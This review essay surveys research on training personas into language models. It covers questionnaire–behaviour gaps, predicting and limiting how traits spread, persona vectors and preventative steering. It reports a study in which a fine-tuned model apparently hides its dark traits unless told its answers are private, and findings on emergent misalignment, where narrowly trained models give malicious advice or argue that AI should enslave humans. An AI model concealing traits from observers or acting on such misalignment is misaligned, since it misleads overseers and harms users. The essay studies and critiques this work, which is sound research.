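In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether training gives a model a stable personality or only steadier questionnaire answers. They used 2,467 essays, each labelled with whether the writer was high or low on each Big Five trait, giving 32 possible profiles. They trained five models with SFT, and four of them also with DPO and ORPO, which used an essay by someone with a different profile as the rejected answer. Each model then wrote an essay and answered a personality questionnaire with that essay in its context.

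The questionnaire was given in three versions, which took answers as numbers, phrases or letters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%. Rajput and colleagues report that preference training also made answers steadier, but their table of variances covers only SFT. Lower variance can also be a bad sign, since a model that gave the middle answer to every question would have none. Rajput and colleagues calculated the variance over all 32 profiles, so some of the lost variance may have been differences that the model was supposed to express.

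A model passed for a profile only if its answers were right on all five traits, so guessing would pass for about one of the 32 profiles. The trained models passed for three at most, and Gemma-7B passed for three without any training. Training may still have had a small effect on single traits, because a model that got each trait right 60% of the time would pass for only about 2.5 profiles (32 × 0.6⁵). But neither SFT, DPO nor ORPO made the models reliably match a whole profile.

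Rajput and colleagues blame the essays, which people wrote freely and which may reveal little about some traits. Persona statements express the trait directly and might work better, but a developer who sees more consistent answers after training still has to check that they are the right ones.

### A questionnaire with two audiences

Lulla and colleagues' antisocial models scored high on a questionnaire they hadn't been trained on. Song and Qi (2026) found in *ANCHOR* that such a result can depend on what the prompt says about who will see the answers. They trained Qwen3-235B with SFT on 598 examples of manipulative or callous replies, then gave it the Short Dark Triad questionnaire.

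Under normal conditions, the trained model scored low on the three dark traits, particularly psychopathy. When the prompt added that the answers were only for internal use and that the model could be as honest as possible, it scored high on all three, a difference of 1.04 points. An untrained copy role-playing someone with dark traits scored high with both prompts.

Song and Qi conclude that the trained model had learned to conceal its dark traits under observation, as a manipulative person would. A simpler explanation is that the model responds to differences in wording. The second prompt both promised privacy and invited frankness, so either could have raised the scores. An ordinary questionnaire may also resemble the requests that the model originally learned to answer pleasantly, while an invitation to speak freely may be closer to the new training examples. The model would then have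 learned to show the dark persona in response to only some prompts, without learning to conceal it.

The role-playing copy is an inconclusive control because its prompt already specified which traits to show, leaving little for another sentence to change. A better control would be the original model with no role, tested under both wordings. Researchers could also vary the promise of privacy and the invitation to be honest separately. If the model is hiding its traits, the promise alone should raise its scores, and the invitation should have little effect when the answers are public. Until such tests are done, a low score under one wording is weak evidence that a trait is absent.

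### What models write

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-reports with their writing. The questionnaire asked about habits that matter in a chatbot, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, and each model answered every item 30 times. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

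On average, the models' self-reports had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those of three judge models, so the replies differed in ways that an accurate self-report could have matched. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance, and it was −0.14 for guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

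The models' answers didn't even agree across two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one kind, the models rated a statement, and in the other, they chose between four actions in a short scenario. When both kinds covered the same habits, the resulting rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Contreras also found a problem with using a judge model to score free text, as many studies of trained personas do. On responsiveness, a broad measure of being a helpful assistant, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who relied on judge models alone would have thought the questionnaire worked. The evidence for this difference is modest, since it comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04.

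Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings and recommendation rates aren't directly comparable, so the stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

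### Forced choice and political stances

The same problem affects tests of political stance. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Röttger and colleagues among the work showing that models' survey answers often differ from their open-ended ones. In later work by Weeber and colleagues, models trained on right-wing manifesto statements shifted far to the right on a questionnaire but still mostly wrote left-leaning text.

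One reason is that a forced choice can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model must answer Yes or No to 100 right-wing statements, and training raises the probability of Yes from 0.48 to 0.52 on each. If a researcher counts only the more probable answer, the model's score rises from 0 to 100. If the researcher samples the answers instead, the score rises only from about 48 to 52. Weeber and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling repeatedly.

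Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't remove the effect of telling it to choose. Taubenfeld and colleagues let models write freely but told them to commit to one course of action. Where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 sampled answers still agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. Forcing a model to choose an answer about abortion or taxes could make its political stance look just as firm.

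A forced choice also hides refusals. If training stops a model from refusing to answer political questions, its score on a forced-choice test may stay the same even though users start getting political opinions from it.

Open answers have a weakness too, since the wording of a request can suggest a side. A forced-choice test is still appropriate for a model that will fill in surveys or choose between fixed options. For a chatbot, a developer would also need to record how often the model takes a side.

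### Choices in a task

Han and colleagues gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then adapted several tasks from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked the model how many of 32 cards to turn over, after telling it that some would earn points and others would lose them. To measure bias, they had it pair names from different social groups with good or bad words. One measure of honesty compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with their accuracy, and a second compared that confidence with its confidence when it reviewed the answers. To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a conflicting opinion from the user.

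Research on people suggests which traits should go with which behavior, such as more self-regulation with less stereotyping. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 43% to 50% for smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance.

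This part of the study could easily have missed real links between how a model describes itself and how it acts. Han and colleagues looked for these links within each model, changing only the default system prompt, the randomness setting and the run. If a model's self-control score hardly varies under these changes, it can't predict much about the model's behavior.

Their persona test avoids that weakness because adding a persona to the prompt changed self-reports a great deal. They measured how well a model's scores predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. In one comparison, a one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained an agreeable persona by about 52, while the same rise in sycophantic behavior multiplied them by only 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, the largest multiplier for sycophancy was about 1.4.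 A persona with strong self-regulation did not significantly change risk-taking in the card game.

Training changes a model's weights, so it might affect choices more than a prompt does. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Myers-Briggs personality preferences: Thinking, which emphasizes logic and consistency, and Feeling, which emphasizes personal values and relationships. They used DPO on 12,159 pairs of opposing replies to train a Thinking and a Feeling variant of each of four small models.

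On a 46-item questionnaire, Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer 63.0% of the time before training, 82.6% after Feeling training and 39.1% after Thinking training. Prompting the untrained model changed its answers more than training did, to 93.5% with a Feeling prompt and 8.7% with a Thinking prompt. Liu and colleagues then tested how the variants interpreted situations, made decisions alone and responded to others. The table gives some of the results as percentages for the Thinking variant, the untrained model and the Feeling variant, in that order.

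| Level and response | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: calls an indirect reply unclear | 2.7 / 23.9 / 72.4 | 10.7 / 27.9 / 68.4 | 87.9 / 89.3 / 93.2 | 63.6 / 64.4 / 67.1 |
| Individual decision: picks the machine with fewer past results | 84.2 / 74.3 / 31.3 | 37.8 / 20.9 / 3.4 | 57.5 / 49.0 / 40.0 | 37.5 / 34.0 / 30.6 |
| Interaction: asks for more information about a film | 5.9 / 21.0 / 74.8 | 20.2 / 36.1 / 84.0 | 81.5 / 86.6 / 91.6 | 64.7 / 64.7 / 68.1 |
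| Interaction: accepts a travel proposal | 39.0 / 29.4 / 18.8 | 3.2 / 2.5 / 0.4 | 2.8 / 1.4 / 1.4 | 28.4 / 27.3 / 26.2 |

On each of these measures, the two variants differed in the same direction in all four models. The differences were mostly large in the Llama models and small in the Qwen models. Some other choices didn't change. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, always took the faster, more expensive route in a travel task, whichever way it had been trained.

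A loss of basic ability probably doesn't explain these shifts. Of 24 changes in scores on science, reading and mathematics tests, 22 were below 1.2 percentage points. But the mathematics result depends on how the answers are scored. Both variants of Llama 3.2 3B scored between 78% and 79% when any number in the reply could count as the answer. In a second set of results, where apparently only the last number counted, the Thinking variant scored 35% and the Feeling variant 13%. The training may have affected how the models end their answers.

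It is less clear that the shifts express the intended trait. A preference for logic does not obviously explain choosing the machine with less evidence. The Feeling variants of both Llama models labeled more replies unclear, asked more questions and more often held a stock instead of trading it, which looks more like general hesitancy than concern for others. On a lottery task, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B chose riskier lotteries more often than the untrained model. It also chose option B 91% of the time, up from 58%, so part of the effect may come from a bias toward that letter.

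Liu and colleagues also prompted each variant to show the opposite preference. They count the direction of the trained shift as retained in 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%): 78.6% for interpretation, 68.8% for individual decisions and 78.1% for interaction. The 102 include about 26 cases in which their tables show no difference from the original model, with or without the opposing prompt. Without those cases, the share falls to about 68%.

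The count can also include effects of the prompt as if they came from training, because it compares the prompted variant with the unprompted original model. Giving both the same prompt is fairer. With no prompt for either model, the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 43 points less often than the original. With a Thinking prompt for both, the difference was 12 points, so the prompt removed most, but not all, of the trained preference.

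The study is still good evidence that preference training can change choices as well as self-descriptions. But it used full replies as training answers, so applying the same DPO method to persona statements might change behavior much less.

Training on choices also seems to change self-descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risk-seeking decisions described themselves as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, is enough to produce this kind of self-awareness. A developer who wants a model to act cautiously might therefore do better to train it on cautious choices than on statements about caution. Training one copy of a model each way and comparing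 their choices would test this.

### People are inconsistent too

One objection is that people's self-reports also predict their conduct weakly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) accept much of this objection to their own earlier work in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They cite research showing that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific action rarely exceeds about 0.20 in people. Such a correlation accounts for 4% of the variation in the action, so its absence in a model is hardly surprising. People's stated intentions about a particular action predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

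They therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the upcoming task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is within the human range. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behavior under the same conditions.

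Much of this agreement disappeared when the task was in a separate conversation. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while for honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. In a shared conversation, a model can base its choice on the questions and its own earlier answers. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behavior when the conversations were separate. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the link in any of the other models.

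On the implicit bias task, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. The correlation between stated intention and unbiased answers was −0.59 within the same conversation and −0.66 across separate ones. A developer who trusted the self-reports would have been wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, compared models directly with people. They wrote short decision scenarios and kept 11 in which people's choices matched their self-reports to some degree, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.54. They scored self-reports and decisions from 1 to 5 and defined the gap between them as

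gap = average over the Big Five of (self-report − decision)²

The gap between self-ratings and decisions was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.170 for MiniMax-M2.5. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39. A small gap doesn't always mean a consistent character. Qwen3-1.7B's gap was only 0.189, largely because most of its scores were near the middle of the scale.

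The comparison favored people because the researchers chose scenarios that worked for the same group of at most 94 participants. The method also adjusted the decision scores to fit the human distribution, which could widen the gap for a model with extreme self-reports. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the size of the gap than for the claim that models can be less consistent than people.

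Yang and colleagues also assigned personas in the prompt. In 12 of 14 models, decisions missed the target by more than self-reports did, though only barely for DeepSeek-V3 (0.659 against 0.655). In a separate test, models had to name their assigned traits, relate them to the situation and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the average gap by 21%, so part of the problem seems to be that models don't apply a persona they can describe.

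People are inconsistent, so a questionnaire shouldn't be expected to predict every choice, but a developer may still need to know whether training changed a model's conduct. Testing this means comparing the trained model with its untrained copy on the same tasks, in conversations that contain no questionnaire. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach and looks for stable traits in many records of what each model did.

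## Can the spread of a trained persona be predicted or limited?

Developers can partly predict how far a trained persona will spread, and can limit the spread of some. In one large set of experiments, a model's behavior on its training subject predicted its behavior on other subjects with a typical error of about ten percentage points. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery. All of these models learned from written advice, so it is unknown whether the findings apply to models trained on Yes or No answers.

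### Why spread became a safety question

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans in response to questions unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow harmful data.

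How often a trained model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In a control experiment from an earlier report, *Emergent Misalignment*, the broad misalignment didn't appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

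Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice. A company that trains a model on its own records could unknowingly include such examples, so it would help to predict how far the damage would spread.

### One line for several models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a numerical rule to predict how a trained persona spreads. They used SFT to train five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba, whose architecture differs from the others. One persona gave unsafe advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear. The other was sycophantic and agreed with users' false beliefs, such as the belief that it is fine to lower an insulin dose without seeing a doctor.

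The unsafe models learned from either medical or extreme-sports advice. Their tests covered both subjects, as well as cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself repairs and social advice. The sycophantic models learned from either legal or medical conversations, and their tests covered both subjects, as well as finance, security and sports. A judge model counted how many replies showed the persona in each domain.

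Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the rate in the training domain, p_in, with the rate in another domain, p_out:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β determines how quickly the persona grows in the other domain as the model learns it in the training domain, and the intercept α sets the starting level. This β is unrelated to the β in DPO.

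For example, an invented line might have α = −0.5 and β = 0.8. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, that rate converts to 0.994. The line then gives −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.994 = 0.296 for another domain, which converts back to about 62%. The table adds other rates and a line with half the slope.

| Rate in the training domain | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
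| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 98% | 87% | 63% |

Comparing slopes alone can be misleading, because the lower slope predicts less spread only when the model has learned the persona well. The two lines have the same intercept and cross at 50%, so below that point the lower slope predicts more spread.

For each of 14 pairs of domains, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the results from all five models. Each line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates (R² ≥ 0.9). They varied the learning rate a millionfold, so some runs must have learned almost nothing and others nearly everything. Such widely spread points make a high R² easier to reach.

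Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit is a harder test, and the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than using the left-out model's own average, and 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below 0. The typical errors were still almost equal, at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. Errors of that size are acceptable for estimating whether a trait will show up in half of all replies, but far too large for checking that fewer than 1% of replies are dangerous.

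OLMo-3 was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The line fitted to those models would have overestimated how fast unsafe medical advice grew in OLMo-3. A developer would need at least a few runs on a new model before relying on a line fitted to others.

The rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' own rubric, 25.4% of about 547,000 replies were unsafe, but only 4.3% were misaligned under the rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment. The relation was close to linear under both rubrics. Most of the unsafe replies gave bad advice, and far fewer showed the open malice that made emergent misalignment famous.

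### Settings that don't change the slope

Changing the learning rate, training time, weight decay or LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 in any domain, both between full training and LoRA at various ranks and between different amounts of weight decay. These settings could reduce spread, but mainly by making the model learn less in the training domain too. On the invented line, keeping the rate elsewhere below 5% would require keeping the rate in the training domain below about 8%.

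A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose training moves a model some distance s toward the persona, and the transformed rates are

Φ⁻¹(p_in) = a × s − b and Φ⁻¹(p_out) = c × s − d

Here a and c measure how strongly the shift affects each domain, and b and d measure how much each domain resists it. Eliminating s leaves a straight line with slope c/a. A higher learning rate or a second pass over the data increases s, which moves the model further along the line without changing the line. To change the slope, a developer has to change what the model learns, so that the shift affects one domain more relative to the other. Mukherjee and colleagues don't derive their line this way, but these equations fit their results.

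LoRA rank limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, but the persona apparently doesn't need a complicated change, since rank 1 was among the settings tested. The weight decay result is weaker evidence because training was short. One pass over 2,048 examples takes 128 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.0001 even the strongest setting would shrink the weights by only about a tenth of a percent. A penalty that pulled the model strongly back toward its original answers might have a different effect.

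*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with learning schedules. The researchers looked for a way to teach a model the same narrow task with less damage elsewhere, but no run both fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better aligned on other questions.

### Training only the last layers

The slope for unsafe advice did change depending on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

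Because slopes can mislead, they also compared the actual rates at which models showed the persona. They matched 302 runs that trained the first layers with 302 that trained the last layers and had nearly the same rate in the training domain. The median difference across 1,450 comparisons in other domains was only 2 percentage points, but many of these runs had barely learned the persona. When both models in a pair showed it in at least half of their replies in the training domain, the rate in other domains was a median of 28 points lower with last-layer training, and it was lower in 94% of cases. About three quarters of the matched pairs came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the size of the benefit for other models is less certain.

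The same pattern appeared in a task without any persona. When Qwen2.5-14B learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave lower slopes for other kinds of text and other languages. Late layers may learn more locally whatever the task. If so, training them would suit a bank that wants a cautious tone only in answers about investments, while a developer who wants a trait to show everywhere might do better to train early layers or the whole model.

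The choice of layers made almost no difference to the spread of sycophancy. Models trained on legal conversations were about equally sycophantic in every domain. The form of the data may explain this. In the examples Mukherjee and colleagues print, the user states a belief and the model confirms it, and a model that has learned to do this needs to learn nothing more to do it about sports. Persona statements also share one form across all subjects, so last-layer training might not stop a persona from spreading either.

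It is not known why depth matters for unsafe advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers one clue. It compared models' internal features before and after harmful training. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger, while those for refusal and empathy grew weaker. These changes were clearest in the middle layers, while features for the structure of the output dominated the later layers. Updating the first layers can alter everything that happens in the middle layers, but updating the last layers cannot, because they run afterward.

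Evidence from activation steering only partly supports this idea. When Mukherjee and colleagues added an "unsafe" vector to one layer at a time, the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, which fits the idea. But the slope did not change consistently with depth. Knowing which layer best produces a behavior may therefore be of little help in predicting how far training at that layer will spread it.

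### Would the line hold for Yes or No answers?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured their line on free-text advice learned through SFT. It is untested on Yes or No preference data, and there are reasons to expect that it may not hold there.

Rates in different domains have different starting points. A rate of 50% on a balanced set of persona statements can mean that the model has learned nothing, but for unsafe advice it is already a large change. The rate on held-out statements may also soon reach 100%, after which further training could still strengthen the persona in other domains without changing that rate.

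The largest difference is that their tests changed the subject but kept the task the same, since the model always wrote advice. A developer who trains on persona statements usually wants to know whether the persona will carry over to essays and conversations, which differ from the statements in form as well as subject. Training shifted the writing of Weeber and colleagues' political models less than their questionnaire answers, which suggests that any such line would show weak transfer.

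Checking this would take a few dozen training runs. A researcher could train copies of several models on one persona at different learning rates, sample their answers to held-out statements, and have a judge rate their free text.

### Persona vectors

The line needs a trained model before it can predict anything. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to screen data before training. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short definition, an automated process writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviors, then computes

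persona vector = average activity for replies with the trait − average activity for replies without it

This is the same kind of subtraction that gives distinguishability in Im and Li's work, but it uses the model's own replies instead of ready-made statements. Adding the vector to the model's activity makes the model show the trait, which is evidence that the vector affects behavior and isn't just correlated with it. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information).

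To forecast a shift, a developer measures how much further the training replies lie along the vector than the untrained model's own replies to the same prompts. This "projection difference" predicted well which of Anthropic's datasets would produce which traits. The method also worked on single examples from a million real conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some high-scoring examples looked harmless, such as the requests for romantic role-play that scored high for sycophancy.

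For persona statements, the training reply is a single word, so the calculation would compare the model's activity at "Yes" with its activity at "No". It is not known whether that difference carries much information about a trait. The forecast also covers only traits that someone has defined.

The vectors can also limit a shift. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the unwanted trait but made the model less capable. Anthropic's alternative, preventative steering, adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to fit the data. Anthropic reports that this kept the models' behavior good with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

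An independent test found preventative steering less effective. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that made them hallucinate or act sycophantically, raising their trait scores to 89–100%. At the strongest steering setting, hallucination scores were still 70% or higher in every model. Sycophancy scores fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 60% and 76% in two Qwen models.

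The steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which it wasn't aimed at. After training on the hallucination data without steering, the three models complied with 61% to 91% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Steering with the hallucination vector cut this to between 4% and 22%, a far larger effect than it had on hallucination itself. For sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and inconsistent. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same test but fell slightly on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small changes could be noise. MMLU scores barely changed, so checking them alone would not have revealed any of these side effects.

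### The persona selection model

Persona vectors can forecast a shift, but they don't explain why narrow data should cause a broad one. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers a theory, which also underlies the leading explanation of ideological spread. It predicts that training on a reply will make the Assistant, the character that later training refines, more like the sort of character who would give that reply. For example, someone who slips security holes into code without being asked may be malicious, and a malicious person would also give harmful advice about other things.

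The theory explains the control with the security class, because a teacher who writes insecure code for students isn't being malicious. It also explains a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly requests the bad behavior. The training replies stay the same, but they are now evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between teaching a child to bully and teaching one to play a bully on stage.

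If this is right, the wording around a persona statement should matter as much as the statement. When the question is "Is the following statement something you would say?", each Yes is evidence about the Assistant. A Yes to "Would a cautious investor say this?" shows only that the Assistant knows about investors, so the trait should spread less. Lulla and colleagues' training prompt told models to simulate a personality, which is close to the second wording, so training without that prompt would also test this theory.

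Studies of models' internals suggest that the characters exist before later training. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. Later training mostly changes how strongly a model expresses them, and it suppresses them mainly at the DPO stage. This is encouraging for preference training on persona statements, since it suggests that DPO can strengthen or weaken an existing trait without having to create one.

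Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Later training might also give a model goals that belong to no character, or a mechanism that switches between characters for some purpose, such as keeping users engaged. The theory is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model that contradicts itself within a few lines, which few people would do, tried and failed to play a consistent character.

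### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment does not require a change of character. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way and measured the distance between the untrained model's internal activity on each one and its average activity on the training prompts. After harmful training, closer prompts tended to draw more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity on a prompt before training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

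This fits Im and Li's equation for preference training, where influence also depends on similarity. It would mean that persona statements, which the model represents as very similar to one another, affect responses to ordinary requests only weakly.

Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so the correlation is probably weaker for single prompts. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to give evil answers. For insecure code, the closer prompts weren't more open-ended, but the pattern still held.

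Their experiment on format is harder for the persona account to explain. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. If the model were only inferring who would say such things, the format shouldn't matter so much. Prompting an untrained model to be evil also produced no link between distance and evilness, so training doesn't seem to switch on a character the way a prompt does.

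In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked four models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers 73% of the time, up from 19%, and it often changed its answer when asked the same question again in the same role. Scores on MMLU didn't detectably fall, so a loss of general ability doesn't explain this.

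But training on secure code had some of the same effects. It raised the share of extreme answers from GPT-4o to 48%, and across the four models it caused most of the loss in consistency. Costa and Vicente also argue that the misaligned models still rated care and fairness highly when answering as themselves, while the original models rated them low when playing a toxic character. This is evidence against the misaligned models having simply switched to such a character, though a manipulative character might also claim to care.

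Some of the findings may reflect accidents in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the good and bad replies differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick correction disappeared. Persona data could have a similar problem if, for example, the statements to endorse were longer than those to reject.

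### Evidence that would separate them

Nadaf tried to test the persona account by intervening in Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the same replies through the model twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that was similar across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the model without the bad-advice training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

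So the directions exist in advance and can cause the behavior. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment can't show that they spread the behavior from one subject to another. Nadaf also found that models trained on insecure code meant for teaching gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the plain version, the reverse of the original control's result. The rates were all below 10%, so this may be noise, but the original control supports one of the best arguments for the persona account and needs repeating on more models.

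That control could also help show whether persona or distance explains the broad misalignment. If the two versions of the code data are equally far from the test questions but only one causes broad misalignment, distance can't be the whole explanation. If the teaching version is further away, the evidence for the persona explanation is somewhat weaker.

To study collapse, Costa and Vicente suggest training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. If the model still became broadly misaligned, its own character could have changed without damage to its ability to play other characters.

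Either a shared character or a fixed distance between subjects could produce Mukherjee and colleagues' line, so it doesn't favor either explanation yet. If the distance explanation is right, the persona should also reach nearby domains more easily than remote ones. Mukherjee and colleagues already have lines for ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice, so testing this would require measuring the distances between those domains but no new training.

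## How does statement training compare with other ways of shaping character?

Training on agree-or-disagree statements takes little data and computing power, but a few examples in a prompt can shift a model's answers to such statements with even less. Developers who want to change a model's behavior train it on whole replies instead. Recent studies at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this training generalizes best when the replies cover varied, realistic situations. The studies used different models and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

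| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the persona or a few examples | Nothing in the model itself |
| Activation steering | Contrasting examples from which to compute a vector | The model's internal activity while it runs |
| Statement training | A few dozen to a thousand labeled statements | The weights, through one-word answers |
| Dialogue training | Thousands of replies that show the trait | The weights, through whole replies |
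| Character training | A list of traits, and a model that can write and rank replies | The weights, through whole replies |
| Reinforcement learning on behavior | Realistic situations with grading criteria | The weights, through whole replies |

### A few examples in place of training

PICLe, short for Persona In-Context Learning, uses training only to choose good examples for a prompt. Choi and Li fine-tune a copy of the model to write a persona's statements, then give every statement x in the training set the score

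δ = log p_tuned(x) − log p_original(x)

Each statement is scored by how much more probable fine-tuning made it. The three highest-scoring statements go into the prompt with their Yes or No answers, and the original model then answers a new statement. For narcissism, one of the chosen statements was "I am more entitled than others to special treatment and recognition". Ranking statements by the fine-tuned model's probability alone favored short, vague ones such as "I am unique".

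With no examples in its prompt, the chat version of Llama-2-7B matched the answer key on 65.5% of held-out statements. The table shows its scores with three examples, for each way Choi and Li chose them.

| Choice of examples | From all statements | Only from statements that fit the persona |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Most similar to the test statement | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| PICLe | 88.1% | 93.1% |

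Most of the gain came from including examples at all. Three random statements that fit the persona worked better than the ones PICLe chose from the whole set. When PICLe also chose only from statements that fit, it beat random choice by just 1.6 points. PICLe's fine-tuning step is therefore hardly worth doing on this model, since a developer already needs the labels to show each example with its answer. The model wasn't just copying the Yes answers in its prompt, because that would have scored 50%.

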